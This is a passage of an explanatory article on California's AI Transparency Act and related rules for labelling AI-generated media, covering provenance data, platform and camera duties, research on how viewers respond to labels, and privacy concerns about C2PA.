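California's AI Transparency Act covers generators, platforms and cameras, with a different starting date for each. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, gives the first date as 1 August, but the text of the law gives 2 August. Two acts signed on 30 September 2026 then changed the details.

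One of them, SB 1000, removed the exemption for AI generators with fewer than a million monthly users, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Each provider must add a hidden disclosure that is very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible, and offer a free tool for checking it. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. The disclosure requirement also doesn't cover minor changes such as cropping or adjusting brightness. If a resident only brightened real flood footage with an AI tool, California wouldn't require anyone to mark the file.

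The other act, AB 2713, revised the duties of large platforms. The revised duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. A messaging service counts as mass messaging if people can send something to more than 100 users at once. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) requires these platforms to detect provenance data, show clearly whether it identifies a file as AI-generated or recorded by a camera, and let users inspect it. Where technically feasible, they must also not knowingly strip this data from files people upload or download.

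California's requirements apply to cameras last. Under the rule in GovBuddy's *AB 853* (2025), devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must add a hidden record by default and give users the option of including the manufacturer, the device and the time of recording.

| Who has to act | Main duty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| EU, providers of generators | Mark output in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
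| EU, professional users of generators | Label deepfakes clearly | 2 August 2026 |
| California, makers of generators | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026, revised on 30 September |
| California, sites that offer models for download | Don't knowingly offer generators that omit the disclosure | 1 January 2027 |
| California, large platforms | Detect, show and preserve provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
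| California, makers of cameras and phones | Add a hidden record by default on new devices | 1 January 2028 |

The rule for platforms directly addresses the failure that The Washington Post found, and it should make hidden labels harder to defend because it requires the information to be conspicuous. Its effect will depend on what courts consider technically feasible. A platform might argue that it can't preserve a video's manifest when it re-encodes the video, but it can still read the manifest first and show the result.

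The rule also doesn't require platforms to act on data that is incompatible with widely adopted specifications. Apple uses its own format, so a platform could probably discard the proof attached to a reference image without breaking the rule.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court treated a platform's failure as one violation a day, a full year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford. The penalty would be much larger if the court counted every stripped file as a violation.

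For cameras, the act doesn't mention secure hardware or attestation. It leaves those details to industry standards, and C2PA's two assurance levels have considerably different requirements. Before the act passed, the industry group TechNet (2025) opposed it, arguing that signing by default would be impractical for equipment sold to businesses and could raise prices "with little demonstrated benefit". That was a reasonable complaint while platforms were deleting the provenance data. Platforms' duties under the act begin a year before camera makers', so there should be better evidence of the benefit by 2028.

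### What viewers make of a label

Labels can work when people notice them. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who found that labelling content as AI-generated was effective at informing people it was fake. Provenance information is harder to interpret because it describes a file's history, while a viewer usually wants to know whether the picture is true.

For *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to judge social media posts with and without provenance information. This information often led people to doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images. But when it was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest pictures. They tended to confuse the reliability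 of the provenance information with the credibility of the content.

If a platform re-encoded the resident's flood video but kept the old manifest, viewers would see a failed check and might conclude that the video was fake, when the platform had only compressed it.

Labels can also change how people see unlabeled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested warnings on news headlines. In one experiment with 1,568 people, participants who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, participants were willing to share about 36% of the false headlines without one. That figure fell to 27% when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

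If video works the same way, a platform that labels half of its synthetic clips makes the other half more convincing. Camera labels might counteract this, since viewers would no longer take a missing warning as approval. But headlines are a poor substitute for video, and the experiment's verification marks indicated that a story was true, which a camera's signature can't do.

Camera labels could also help against people who dismiss real footage as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a true scandal misinformation, using experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The tactic won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but it largely failed when they had seen video of it. Those experiments predate generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Xue and colleagues found that viewers now often mistake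 genuine clips for synthetic ones. The tactic may therefore work better today, though only a new experiment could show by how much.

### The privacy objection

Provenance data that helps a newsroom trust a clip can also help someone find the person who filmed it. Masnick (2026) retells an example from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary film-maker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to share it anonymously with investigative reporters. The file's provenance data could identify her, even though she never used AI.

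WITNESS generally supports transparency rules and took part in the work on the EU's code, so it objects to careless design. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a long technical review, reaches a similar conclusion. C2PA lets people remove some sensitive details and wants its use to be optional, but World Privacy Forum found that some kinds of data can't be removed and that products might override the guidance. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that the system could contribute to "human rights violations" and that governments might abuse it.

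Google's single-use certificates and Apple's reference images partly address the privacy problem by keeping photographers anonymous to outsiders. California's law also doesn't require platforms to keep or show personal information, and the records that they must let users inspect are those that can't reasonably be tied to a particular user. Becker's office was less careful when it announced that people would "in many cases" be able to find out who created a file.

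None of this would necessarily protect the film-maker. A well-designed camera can leave her name out, but her editing software may put it back in. An optional feature also stops being optional in practice if distributors insist on it. The World Privacy Forum points out that missing C2PA data can count against a file, so fewer people may believe footage from someone who opts out for safety. The Forum's review ended in mid-2025 and didn't cover the conformance programme, but that programme concentrates on the security of signatures, and a securely signed file can still contain a name that should have been left out.

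### People whose cameras can't sign

People with older or cheaper phones face the same suspicion, though they didn't choose to. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, according to The Next Web, and California's rule won't cover devices already in use. If Californians replaced a quarter of their phones each year from 2028, and the rule covered every replacement, half would still be using an exempt phone at the end of 2029. In practice, replacing the exempt phones will take longer, because shops will keep selling older models and people will buy second-hand.

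Today, the lack of a signature is only weak evidence that a clip is synthetic. Suppose viewers see 1,000 genuine clips and 1,000 synthetic ones, and cameras have signed 2% of the genuine clips and none of the synthetic ones. An unsigned clip then has a 51% chance of being synthetic, compared with 50% for a clip chosen at random. If cameras signed 90% of the genuine clips, the chance would rise to 91%, and viewers would have good reason to distrust unsigned footage. But 100 of the 1,100 unsigned clips would still be genuine, and many of those would come from people who couldn't afford a newer phone or who had turned signing off to protect themselves.

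YouTube tells viewers that a missing camera label doesn't mean anyone has modified a video. That advice is sound for now, but it will become harder to follow as more cameras sign their footage. A newsroom can investigate an unsigned clip in other ways, but a viewer scrolling past it probably won't.

Apps could narrow the gap, since YouTube accepts signed videos from suitable mobile apps as well as from cameras. Apps would let some people sign videos without buying a new device, though an older phone may lack the secure hardware needed for the higher assurance level. The resident would also have to install the app before the street flooded.
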